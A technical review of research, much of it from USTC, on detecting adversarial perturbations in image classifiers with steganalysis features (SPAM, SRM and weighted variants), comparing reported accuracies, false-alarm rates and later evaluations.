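# Adversarial examples as hidden signals: steganalysis-based detection and reversible adversarial examples from the University of Science and Technology of China

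## How adversarial perturbations resemble hidden messages

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In images, the change is usually too small to see. A photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but the classifier, the program that labels images, now gives it a different label. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original.

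In 2018 a group at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, began to treat adversarial perturbations as a kind of hidden signal. The group works on information hiding, the study of how to put data into images and find it there. It developed two methods from a comparison between attacking a classifier and hiding a message. The first, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, detects adversarial images with tools that other researchers had built to find secret messages. The second makes reversible adversarial examples, which contain what an authorised user needs to restore the original image.

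### Adversarial examples and the basic attacks

An image classifier takes in pixel values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures how far that output is from the right label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, using the gradient of the loss to find the direction of each adjustment. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and how strongly.

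Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a wrong label and found a barely visible one for every image and network they tried. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half of them right, whereas adversarial perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. They also found that adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that they fool models other than the one they were made for. Across six models of handwritten digits, the transfer rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. The weakness has persisted through more than a decade of research and is still the subject of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*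 (2026).

Most attacks need some limit on the perturbation, because the task would be trivial if the attacker could repaint the whole picture. A common choice is ε (epsilon), the most that any pixel value may change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this limit as a budget for each pixel, with no restriction on how many pixels change.

The simplest attack spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

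$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label and J the loss. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so nearly every pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested values of ε from 2 upwards on the 0–255 scale. Even the smallest roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, then a standard image classifier.

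Three other attacks come up again and again in the USTC work:

- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small FGSM steps and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step it clips the result so that no pixel strays more than ε from the original. The USTC group's earlier papers call it IGSM.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approximates the classifier near the image by a linear one, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its perturbations were about a tenth the size of FGSM's.
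- The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the problem as one of optimisation. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that stays positive for as long as the true label has the highest score.

Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3 mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by one level out of 255. The simplest programs for hiding messages in images also put their data in the lowest-order bit.

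### Hiding a message and finding it

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an image so that nobody suspects it is there. The sender takes an ordinary image, called the cover, and slightly changes some of its pixel values to encode the message. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide its existence.

Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages from an image's statistics. The analyst normally has no original to compare the suspect image with, so has to compare it with what is typical of unaltered photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, because they usually show the same bit of wall or sky, and the small differences between them follow regular patterns. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) describes steganalysis as the art of detecting weak perturbations in images, and notes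 that researchers already use it for other purposes, such as detecting that someone has blurred or spliced a picture.

Reversible data hiding lets the receiver extract the hidden data and then recover the original image exactly. Ordinary steganography permanently alters the cover image, which doesn't matter if the cover is only a disguise, but reversible data hiding is meant for cases where the image matters too. The USTC group's second method depends on this exact recovery.

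### "Accidental steganography"

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* that adversarial attacks and steganography both perturb pixel values and so alter the dependence between neighbouring pixels. Steganalysis detects hidden messages by modelling that dependence, so it should also detect adversarial perturbations.

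Suppose four pixels in a row from a patch of sky have the values 120, 121, 121 and 122. The differences from each pixel to the next are 1, 0 and 1. If FGSM with ε = 2 pushes the values up, down, up and down, they become 122, 119, 123 and 120, and the differences become −3, 4 and −3. Nobody would see this on a screen, but a smooth patch of sky rarely produces jumps like that, and a program that counts such differences over a whole photograph has a great many to work with.

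Jiayang Liu is the first author of that paper, and Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu are among the co-authors. Zhang and Yu also helped develop GINA, a steganography method for colour images that Bonnet and colleagues rank among the best available. The group also did the reverse in *Adversarial Examples Against Deep Neural Network Based Steganalysis* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which uses adversarial examples to prepare covers that neural steganalysers would judge clean, with or without a message inside.

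Liu and colleagues credit the idea to Goodfellow and colleagues and quote them twice, with different wording each time. One quotation is "the adversarial attack can be treated as a sort of accidental steganography"; the other changes the opening words to "adversarial examples can be thought of". Neither matches the original, which is "We can think of this as a sort of 'accidental steganography'", where "this" refers to something more specific than adversarial attacks in general.

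Goodfellow and colleagues used the idea of steganography to describe the behaviour of a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Even when ε is tiny, the output can change a lot because n is huge (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values). The model ends up responding to the one signal that lines up with its weights, although the image contains other signals that are far stronger. In this comparison, the classifier is the unintended receiver of a message that a person looking at the picture misses.

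The original remark is about why the classifier reacts to a perturbation, while the USTC argument is about what the perturbation does to the image. A perturbation could in principle line up perfectly with a classifier's weights and still leave the relations between neighbouring pixels looking ordinary. So although the remark suits the detector as a motto, it is not evidence that the detector should work.

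Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, quoted the remark correctly and took it more literally. They built a single linear layer that leaves natural images alone but turns a suitably perturbed image into a completely different picture. To do this, they found directions in which natural images hardly vary and made the layer extremely sensitive along them. The sender writes the second picture into those directions, scaled down to almost nothing. They also applied the method to a network that reads house numbers. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the median perturbation needed to attack it fell from 1.5 to 0.067. The researchers had deliberately made these networks vulnerable, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary adversarial examples work the same way. But it does give some reason to hope for detection, because if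 perturbations tend to lie where natural images hardly vary, a good statistical description of natural images could help detect them.

### An earlier detector

In March 2018, three months before the USTC preprint appeared, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) at the University of Innsbruck tried steganalysis on adversarial examples in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*. They knew of no earlier attempt, and named as their closest predecessor a paper that compared attacks on machine learning with attacks on digital watermarks. The USTC preprint, by Liu and colleagues, does not cite the Innsbruck paper, so the two groups may well have had the idea independently.

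Their detector is very simple by the standards of steganalysis. It predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, as half the sum of the four adjacent ones minus a quarter of the sum of the four at the corners. Then it averages the prediction errors over the image, giving more weight to smooth areas, where prediction is easier. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector classifies the image as adversarial. The researchers set the threshold at the highest average among 50,000 unaltered training images to make false alarms very unlikely, and they saw none in their tests.

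They tested it on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, against projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated gradient attack much like BIM. They attacked two networks. One was ordinary; its makers had retrained the other on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3 so that it would resist them. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. The detector caught the following shares of adversarial images:

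| ε | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The missed detections in the right-hand column matter less than they seem to, because the retrained network still labels most images correctly at the smaller values of ε, so many of the adversarial images that the detector missed did no harm. Schöttle and colleagues therefore argued for combining the two defences, since retraining handles small perturbations and the large ones that defeat it are the easiest to detect by steganalysis. They report that with the detector in front, accuracy never fell below 96% for the retrained network or below 50% for the ordinary one. In the published version they also claim perfect separation of adversarial and unaltered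 images on the retrained network from ε = 0.31, which can't be right as it stands, because their own table has the detector catching 13.7% at 0.33. Their first tests suggested that attacks on the retrained network are harder to detect because they change pixels more uniformly, so that the neighbours still predict each pixel fairly well.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to photographs. The detector caught nothing at an ε of 0.05, which is about 13 levels out of 255 on this scale. In most of their experiments on photographs, Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 levels, because up to that strength a viewer notices a little noise at most. MNIST digits are also nearly pure black and white, which probably makes perturbations easier to detect than they would be in grass or fur. Schöttle and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and tried to get around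 it. Bonnet and colleagues later called the steganalyser rudimentary and the images tiny, and noted that its makers had presented it as a proof of concept.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is that a steganographer has a message to deliver, while an attacker only needs to cause a wrong label. The steganographer's changes must encode the message so that the receiver can read it, and a longer message needs more changes. This difference matters in practice when someone tries to do both at once. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) points out that simply adding an adversarial perturbation to an image that carries a message may make the message impossible to extract.

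A steganographer has more freedom than an attacker to choose where the changes go. Modern steganographic methods rate each pixel by how easily a change there could be detected, and put the message where changes blend in. The basic attacks don't rate pixels this way. FGSM and BIM cap the size of the perturbation, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner minimise it, but none of them accounts for whether the differences between neighbouring pixels still look natural. In this respect, adversarial examples should be easier to detect than well-hidden messages, at least until attackers start trying to avoid detection.

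Bonnet and colleagues add that steganography is more random than an attack. Messages vary, so embedding twice in the same cover almost never gives the same result, whereas they describe an attack as always turning a given image into the same adversarial version. Attacks that start from a random point near the image are an exception. This predictability helps the defender, who usually owns the classifier and can compute much the same gradient as the attacker did. The USTC detector uses this to estimate which pixels an attack would have changed.

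The last difference is a bigger problem for the whole approach, and Schöttle and colleagues recognised it from the start. In steganalysis, only the unaltered images are natural. The steganographer's method determines what the message-carrying images look like, so there is an artificial class to recognise. In classification, both classes are natural, since there are real photographs of pandas and of whatever the attacker wants the panda to be classified as. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that a perfect adversarial example would have the same distribution as natural images of one class or the other, leaving nothing for steganalysis to detect. The attacks of 2018 were far from perfect in this sense and left traces between neighbouring pixels. But an adversarial example is defined only by a small change and a wrong label, so an attack does not have to leave such traces to succeed.

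## Detecting adversarial images with steganalysis

At CVPR in 2019, Liu and colleagues presented a detector that searches for traces of an attack in the relations between neighbouring pixels. Schöttle and colleagues had reduced each image to one average prediction error. The USTC group instead computes hundreds or thousands of statistics for each image and trains a classifier on them to distinguish normal images from adversarial ones.

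The group took these statistics from two existing sets of steganalysis features, SPAM, with 686 numbers per image, and the spatial rich model (SRM), with 34,671. Its own contribution was to give more weight to the pixels that an attack would probably change. It seems to have added this weighting a little later. The June 2018 abstract of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Based on Steganalysis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes only a detector built on pixel differences, and the weighting appears in the abstract of the retitled revision.

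### SPAM: how pixel differences follow one another

In *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) designed SPAM mainly to detect a steganographic method that randomly raises or lowers pixel values by one. They reasoned that sensor noise is largely independent of the scene, but the camera then interpolates colours, removes noise and applies filters, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels statistically dependent. A hidden message adds noise without this dependence.

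Pevný and colleagues describe neighbouring pixels by the difference between their values. A greyscale image allows 65,536 possible pairs of values, many of which occur too rarely for their frequencies to be estimated. In about 10,700 photographs, they found that the difference between two neighbours hardly depends on how bright they are, so they could discard the brightness and keep only the difference, which has 511 possible values. Since most differences in a photograph are small, they narrowed the range further, to whole numbers from −3 to 3.

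For the left-to-right direction, SPAM subtracts from each pixel the one to its right, so a rise in brightness gives a negative number:

$$A_{i,j} = X_{i,j} - X_{i,j+1}$$

It then takes three successive differences at a time and computes

$$M_{x,y,z} = \Pr\big(A_{i,j+2}=x \mid A_{i,j+1}=y,\; A_{i,j}=z\big)$$

The program finds every place in the image where a difference of z is followed immediately by a difference of y, and calculates the share of those places where the next difference is x. Each of x, y and z can take seven values, so there are 7³ = 343 shares. The program does this in each of eight directions (left, right, up, down and the four diagonals). It then averages the four horizontal and vertical results into one set of 343 numbers and the four diagonal results into another, for a total of 686.

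A row of pixels with the values 100, 101, 101, 102, 102 has the differences −1, 0, −1, 0, which form two overlapping triples, (−1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 0). If an attack raises the third pixel by 2, the row becomes 100, 101, 103, 102, 102 and the differences become −1, −2, 1, 0. The triples are then (−1, −2, 1) and (−2, 1, 0), so changing one pixel has changed both. In a longer row it would change four, and the same pixel also belongs to triples in the other directions.

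Detection relies on the shares of triples over the whole image, because a single odd triple is not enough to reveal an attack. An ordinary photograph of grass contains many of them. Pevný and colleagues also tested versions that used only two successive differences. Widening the range of those versions made them less accurate, whereas adding the third difference reduced the errors considerably. This suggests that, for the steganography they studied, the order of small differences was more informative than the occasional large difference.

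### SRM: many estimates of the noise

SRM extends the same approach. The difference between two neighbouring pixels is a very crude prediction error, because it treats one pixel's value as a guess at the other's. SRM uses 45 predictors, most of them less crude. Each gives a residual for every pixel, which is the difference between the pixel's actual and predicted values. The residuals serve as estimates of the image's noise. Some predictors combine others by taking the smallest or largest of up to five residuals. For instance, if a pixel's horizontal residual is 1 and its vertical residual is −4, the "min" residual is −4 and the "max" residual is 1.

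The program then quantises the residuals, or rounds them to a few allowed values. With a step of 2 and a limit of two steps either way, the allowed values are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so a residual of 9 becomes 4. Finally, it counts how often each pattern of four neighbouring quantised residuals occurs in the image, which gives the co-occurrence counts. With five allowed values, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible patterns for one kind of residual. SRM repeats the count for many kinds of residual and several rounding steps. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), the download page of the Binghamton University group that developed SRM, lists 106 submodels and 34,671 features for the full model.

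Researchers still use SRM as a baseline, with mixed results. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) reports that SRM with a standard classifier detects images hidden inside other images with over 99% accuracy for all but one of the hiding methods the paper covers, and with 80% accuracy for the remaining one. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) compares SRM with seven neural detectors on the same kind of task and finds that it comes last or nearly last against most hiding methods.

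### The modification probability map

SPAM and SRM treat every part of the image alike, but an analyst who knew where the changes were could concentrate on those places. Steganalysts had already tried this. *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images* (Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues, 2014) introduced a variant of SRM that accounts for how likely the steganographer is to change each pixel. Even imprecise knowledge of these probabilities substantially improved detection of three modern steganographic methods.

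Liu and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial attacks. The defender can compute the classifier's gradients but doesn't know which wrong label the attacker had in mind. The group's answer is to pick L labels at random (100 in the experiments), compute the gradient of the loss for each one, and average:

$$P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} f_{nor}\big(|\nabla_X J(X, y_i)|\big)$$

Here X is the image, y_i is one of the chosen labels, and f_nor rescales each gradient map to values between 0 and 1. The modification probability map P has one value per pixel. The group uses this formula for FGSM and BIM. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, it instead runs the attack towards each of the L labels, rescales the sizes of the pixel changes from each run, and averages them across the runs. DeepFool can't target a chosen label, so its map comes from a single run.

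The map's values are probabilities only in a loose sense. Liu and colleagues assume that pixels with larger gradients are more likely to change, but FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The map still improved FGSM detection in their tests, and they don't explain why.

Another difficulty is that the defender has to compute the map from the image that arrives, which may already be adversarial. Liu and colleagues report that an image and its adversarial version have quite similar maps, but they show only one example and do not measure the similarity. The preprint also does not state explicitly whether, in the tests, they computed the map for each adversarial image from that image or from its clean original, which a real defender would not have.

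The map turns SPAM into enhanced SPAM (ESPAM) and SRM into enhanced SRM (ESRM), with the same number of features as before. For ESPAM, the printed formula multiplies each frequency by four probabilities:

$$M'_{x,y,z} = M_{x,y,z}\prod_{k=0}^{3} P_{i,j+k}$$

The group can't have computed exactly this, because M is a frequency for the whole image, while the four values of P belong to four particular pixels, which the formula doesn't specify. Presumably the group applied the weights while counting, so that each occurrence of a triple of differences adds the product of the probabilities at its four pixels, instead of the 1 it would add in plain SPAM.

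ESRM follows Denemark and colleagues more closely. Each time a pattern of four residuals occurs, the program adds the largest of the four probabilities to the count for that pattern:

$$C_{d_0d_1d_2d_3} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\max_{k=0,\dots,3} P_{i,j+k}\Big)\,\big[\,r_{i,j+k}=d_k \text{ for } k=0,\dots,3\,\big]$$

The square bracket equals 1 where the quantised residuals r match the pattern and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the map gives the five pixels of the earlier row the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Under ESPAM, the triple that spans the first four pixels counts for 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, and the one that spans the last four counts for 0.0225 because its product includes the 0.1. Under ESRM, a pattern at either position counts for 0.9, the largest value among its four pixels.

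### The classifier

The last step is to use the features to classify each image as normal or adversarial. For this the group used an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants, another standard tool from steganalysis. A Fisher linear discriminant multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are chosen so that the totals for normal and adversarial images lie as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each class. An image is then classified by which side of a threshold its total falls on.

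With 34,671 features, a single basic discriminant is slow to train and easily overfits the training set. The ensemble combines many small discriminants, each trained on a random subset of the features, and classifies by majority vote. The slides for Kodovský and Fridrich's *Steganalysis in high dimensions* suggest 30 to 150 discriminants with 300 to 3,000 features each. DDE Lab says the ensemble's main advantage over other classifiers is speed, and that its accuracy is about equal to that of a linear support vector machine, which also separates two classes by a weighted sum. *Is ensemble classifier needed for steganalysis in high-dimensional feature spaces?* reports that one suitably regularised linear classifier does just as well as the whole ensemble, which suggests that accuracy depends mostly on the features.

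### Results on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues randomly selected 40,000 images from ImageNet and attacked VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, to make an adversarial version of each. They used 25,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. They set the Carlini-Wagner attack to its lowest confidence level, which requires only that the label change and tends to produce the smallest perturbation.

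For comparison, Liu and colleagues chose a 2017 detector by Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth. It uses a support vector machine (RBF-SVM in the tables) to recognise unusual patterns of activity in the late layers of the network. Liu and colleagues left out several other detectors because they relied on a second neural network or because Carlini and Wagner had already shown that they failed.

The table shows the percentage of images each detector classified correctly, first for normal images and then for adversarial ones. The FGSM and BIM results are for the weakest setting, ε = 2.

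| Detector | FGSM, ε = 2 | BIM, ε = 2 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.9 / 94.3 | 94.0 / 94.1 | 85.5 / 84.8 | 69.6 / 67.8 |
| ESPAM | 97.3 / 97.0 | 97.1 / 96.4 | 88.7 / 86.3 | 80.3 / 83.0 |
| SRM | 97.6 / 97.9 | 96.7 / 97.0 | 94.5 / 94.9 | 88.1 / 90.9 |
| ESRM | 98.1 / 98.1 | 97.1 / 97.2 | 95.0 / 95.3 | 92.3 / 93.4 |
| RBF-SVM | 83.4 / 82.6 | 77.5 / 79.8 | 58.4 / 60.1 | 53.3 / 51.9 |

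ESRM has the best results throughout, and at ε = 8 it classifies more than 99% of FGSM images correctly. The Carlini-Wagner results are more informative because that attack was the hardest to detect. On those images, the rival method does little better than chance and plain SPAM also performs poorly, but SRM classifies most images correctly even without the map. SRM's richer description of the noise therefore accounts for much of the success, and adding the map cuts the remaining errors by about a third.

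The map helps most against the attacks that SPAM detects least well. It adds about 11 points on normal images and 15 on adversarial ones against Carlini-Wagner, compared with two or three points against FGSM. This must be partly because SPAM had little room left to improve on FGSM. But FGSM also spreads its changes about as evenly as an attack can, and Denemark and colleagues had noticed that steganographic methods that concentrated their changes too heavily seemed more vulnerable to this kind of weighting than methods that spread them evenly.

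ESPAM detects FGSM and BIM images nearly as well as SRM, using 686 features instead of 34,671. Liu and colleagues present this as a saving in computation, since SRM takes much longer to compute. The saving is smaller than the feature counts suggest, because ESPAM also needs 100 gradient computations for each image, or 100 complete runs of a slow attack in the case of Carlini-Wagner.

### What the detector has to know in advance

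These accuracies depend on a favourable set-up. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack, and they say they assume the defender knows which attack to expect. The defender apparently knows the attack's strength as well. SPAM's accuracy on normal images rises from 94.9% to 97.1% as FGSM's ε goes from 2 to 8. Changing ε doesn't alter the normal images, so the group must have trained or tuned a separate detector for each value. The preprint doesn't test any detector on an attack it wasn't trained for.

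For practical use, the group proposes running several detectors in parallel, one for each of the main attacks. This would cover the known attacks but cause more false alarms.

The detector also needs large images. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't perform very well on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, because the images are too small, but they give no figures for either dataset. The pixel counts support their explanation. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image contains 928 left-to-right triples of differences, from which SPAM has to estimate 343 shares, while a 224-by-224-pixel image contains 49,504 triples. SRM would have to extract 34,671 features from the CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels.

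Detection accuracy may also depend on the source of the images. Pevný and colleagues say it is well known that the accuracy of steganalysis varies between image collections, and that noisy pictures such as scanned photographs are much harder than compressed ones. ImageNet is probably one of the easier collections, since it consists mostly of compressed pictures from the web.

### False alarms

A detector that gets 92.3% of normal images right raises a false alarm on the other 7.7%. Half of the images in the experiment were adversarial, and the ensemble's default settings assume equal numbers of normal and adversarial images. A website that accepts photographs from the public would receive a far smaller share of adversarial images.

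If 100 of 100,000 incoming images were adversarial, all made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, ESRM would catch about 93 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 7.7% of the 99,900 normal images, or about 7,660, so only about one alarm in 83 would be real. These estimates use the detection rates that Liu and colleagues report, though they don't make the calculation themselves. Against FGSM at ε = 8, where ESRM classifies 99.3% of normal images correctly, the same calculation gives 99 real alarms and roughly 690 false ones.

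Running several detectors increases false alarms. If an alarm from any one of the four ESRM detectors in the table is enough to flag an image, at least 7.7% of normal images would be flagged, and the share could reach 17.5% if no two detectors wrongly flagged the same image. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more adversarial images, and the preprint doesn't report how many.

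How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged image. Liu and colleagues suggest passing it to a second defence that tries to label it correctly despite the perturbation, for example by compressing it before classification. A false alarm then uses some computing time and perhaps reduces accuracy a little, which a busy service could probably accept. If the service rejected every flagged image, or had staff check each one, 7,660 false alarms for 93 real ones would be hard to justify.

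### The claim about secondary attacks

These tests all used attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both at once, which the group calls a secondary attack. Carlini and Wagner did this to several earlier detectors in 2017. When the detector is also a neural network, the attacker can follow its gradient and the classifier's together.

Liu and colleagues claim in the preprint that secondary attacks "cannot be directly performed" on their method, because it consists of hand-designed features and an ensemble of linear discriminants, with no neural network. In the abstract of the CVPR version, they write more cautiously that such attacks "are hard to be directly performed".

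This argument has some merit, because SPAM and SRM count patterns of whole numbers, and counts change in jumps. If the attacker changes a pixel by a tiny amount, usually no count changes, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. This is also a reason to prefer these older features to neural steganalysers, even where the neural ones are more accurate.

But an attacker doesn't need the exact gradient, and may be able to replace the counts with a smooth approximation, or train a neural network to imitate the detector and attack that instead. The ensemble's voting is probably not much of an obstacle either, if a single linear classifier can do the same job. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner overcame defences that had seemed strong because they denied the attacker a usable gradient. They mention this as a weakness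 of other defences but don't discuss whether it applies to their own.

They did not run a secondary attack, and their conclusion lists how to carry one out as an open problem. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later addressed this problem for the SPAM features, but not for SRM.

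## How the steganalysis detector fared in later tests

In the years after Liu and colleagues presented their detector, other researchers, and the USTC group itself, tried steganalysis under harder conditions.

### An attempt to reproduce the 2019 results

In 2020 Bonnet and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer tools. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, a more recent classifier than VGG-16, and tested three steganalysers: plain SRM applied to image brightness, a colour version of SRM with 18,157 features, and SRNet, a deep network that learns its own features. They trained all three on 15,651 pairs of original and adversarial ImageNet photographs, using only the FGSM attack. They then fixed the false alarm rate at 5% and measured the share of adversarial images each detector caught.

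| Attack | Average distortion | SRM | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

The distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. DDN is an attack that looks for a small perturbation by adjusting its direction and size separately.

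Bonnet and colleagues say they could not reproduce the good results that Liu and colleagues reported for SRM. They suggest the difference may be due to their finer attacks or to rounding the pixels to whole numbers, but they didn't test either explanation.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Liu and colleagues attacked a different classifier, trained a detector for each attack, and let the false alarm rate vary. Against Carlini-Wagner, their SRM detector caught 90.9% of adversarial images but also flagged 11.9% of normal ones, more than twice the rate Bonnet and colleagues allowed. A stricter threshold would have lowered the detection rate, and training on FGSM alone would probably have lowered it further.

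These differences can't explain the FGSM results, because both groups trained and tested on FGSM. SRM detected 97.9% of those images with 2.4% false alarms in 2019, but only 72.0% with 5% false alarms in 2020. Much of the gap is probably due to the strength of the attack. The weakest FGSM setting in the 2019 tests changed nearly every pixel value by 2, a distortion of about 776 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Bonnet and colleagues increased the strength only until the label changed, so their distortion averaged 286.

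Rounding could matter as well. Most attacks produce fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store, so Bonnet and colleagues used a rounding procedure that keeps the image misclassified and the distortion low. After rounding, any value that changes must change by at least one level. An image with a distortion of 84 can therefore differ from its original in at most 84² = 7,056 of its 150,528 values, or less than 5%, which leaves SRM with few altered patterns to count.

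SRNet detected these faint perturbations far better. Bonnet and colleagues put the chance that a PGD attack would fool both EfficientNet and SRNet at 5.9%. They also attacked a version of EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples. PGD fooled this version less often (71.8% of the time instead of 88.0%) and needed larger changes, but SRNet detected only 87.5% of the attacked images. The same calculation gives a 9.0% chance of fooling both, so the combined system was slightly easier to fool with the more robust classifier. One reason may be that SRNet was trained only on images from attacks on the ordinary version, though Schöttle and colleagues had also found attacks on a retrained network harder to detect.

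Bonnet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender.

### Perturbations that SRM misses

The USTC group soon reported that its own detector, SRM, fails on very small or sparse perturbations. The finding appears in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), who include Weiming Zhang, Nenghai Yu and researchers from Alibaba, and who describe SRM as the best detector then available. They used ResNet-34 as the classifier for ImageNet and VGG-16 for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. The table gives the accuracy of SRM and of PACA, the detector they built in response. Random guessing would score 50%.

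| Attack | SRM, ImageNet | PACA, ImageNet | SRM, Caltech-256 | PACA, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 53.4% | 98.3% | 82.8% | 97.2% |
| Elastic-net | 74.8% | 89.2% | 83.5% | 90.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 87.2% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| DDN | 65.6% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 97.3% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

SparseFool changes only a few pixels, so the odd patterns this creates are easily lost in SRM's counts. It is less clear why SRM did so much better against SparseFool on Caltech-256, and Chen and colleagues don't discuss it.

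The results for PGD and DDN look like the reverse of those in the 2020 tests, where SRM did worst on PGD and best on DDN, but the two papers ran these attacks at different strengths. Chen and colleagues let PGD change each value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 8 levels out of 255. Bonnet and colleagues used a form of PGD that limits the total distortion, and their DDN images had more than twice the distortion of their PGD images. In both papers, SRM did better against whichever of the two attacks made larger changes.

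Some of the hardest cases that Chen and colleagues tested might not survive being saved as ordinary image files, because their perturbations may be too small. They report an average distance of 0.143 for Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. If that is also on the scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a distortion of about 36 in the units of the 2020 tests, or less than a tenth of a level for a typical pixel value. Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers, which Chen and colleagues don't mention, would probably remove most of such a perturbation.

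### Reading the classifier's confidence

PACA, short for "pixel artifacts and confidence artifacts", relies on a side effect of very small perturbations. An attack that minimizes the perturbation tends to stop just past the boundary between two labels, where the classifier gives the wrong answer with little confidence. PGD allows larger perturbations and usually goes well past the boundary, so the classifier is confidently wrong. Chen and colleagues compared 500 normal images with adversarial ones and found that low confidence distinguished the DDN and elastic-net images, whose pixels show the faintest traces of the attack.

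To measure this, PACA computes a loss from the classifier's own prediction, since the true label is unknown:

$$L(x) = -\log p_{\hat{y}}(x)$$

Here ŷ is the classifier's predicted label and p is the probability it assigned to that label. A prediction with a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.4 has a loss of about 0.92. PACA then takes the absolute value of the gradient of this loss with respect to every pixel, which gives a map the same size as the image. This map reflects the confidence and also contains information about how the classifier reached its answer.

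One neural network takes the image as input, and a second network of the same design takes the gradient map. Each produces scores for "normal" and "adversarial", and PACA adds the two sets of scores. The design borrows from neural steganalysis. For example, the early layers don't use average pooling, because averaging neighbouring values would smooth away the faint noise that the detector is meant to pick up.

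Chen and colleagues removed one stream at a time to see what each contributed on ImageNet:

| Detector | DDN | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Both streams | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Image only | 76.2% | 92.2% |
| Gradient only | 91.1% | 68.5% |

The detector's performance comes almost entirely from the gradient stream against DDN and mostly from the image stream against Carlini-Wagner. Even alone, the image stream beats SRM on both attacks, so part of the improvement comes from replacing the hand-designed features with a neural network. The raw prediction scores were a poor substitute for the gradient map. A small network given only those scores reached 75.8% on DDN and 60.6% on Carlini-Wagner.

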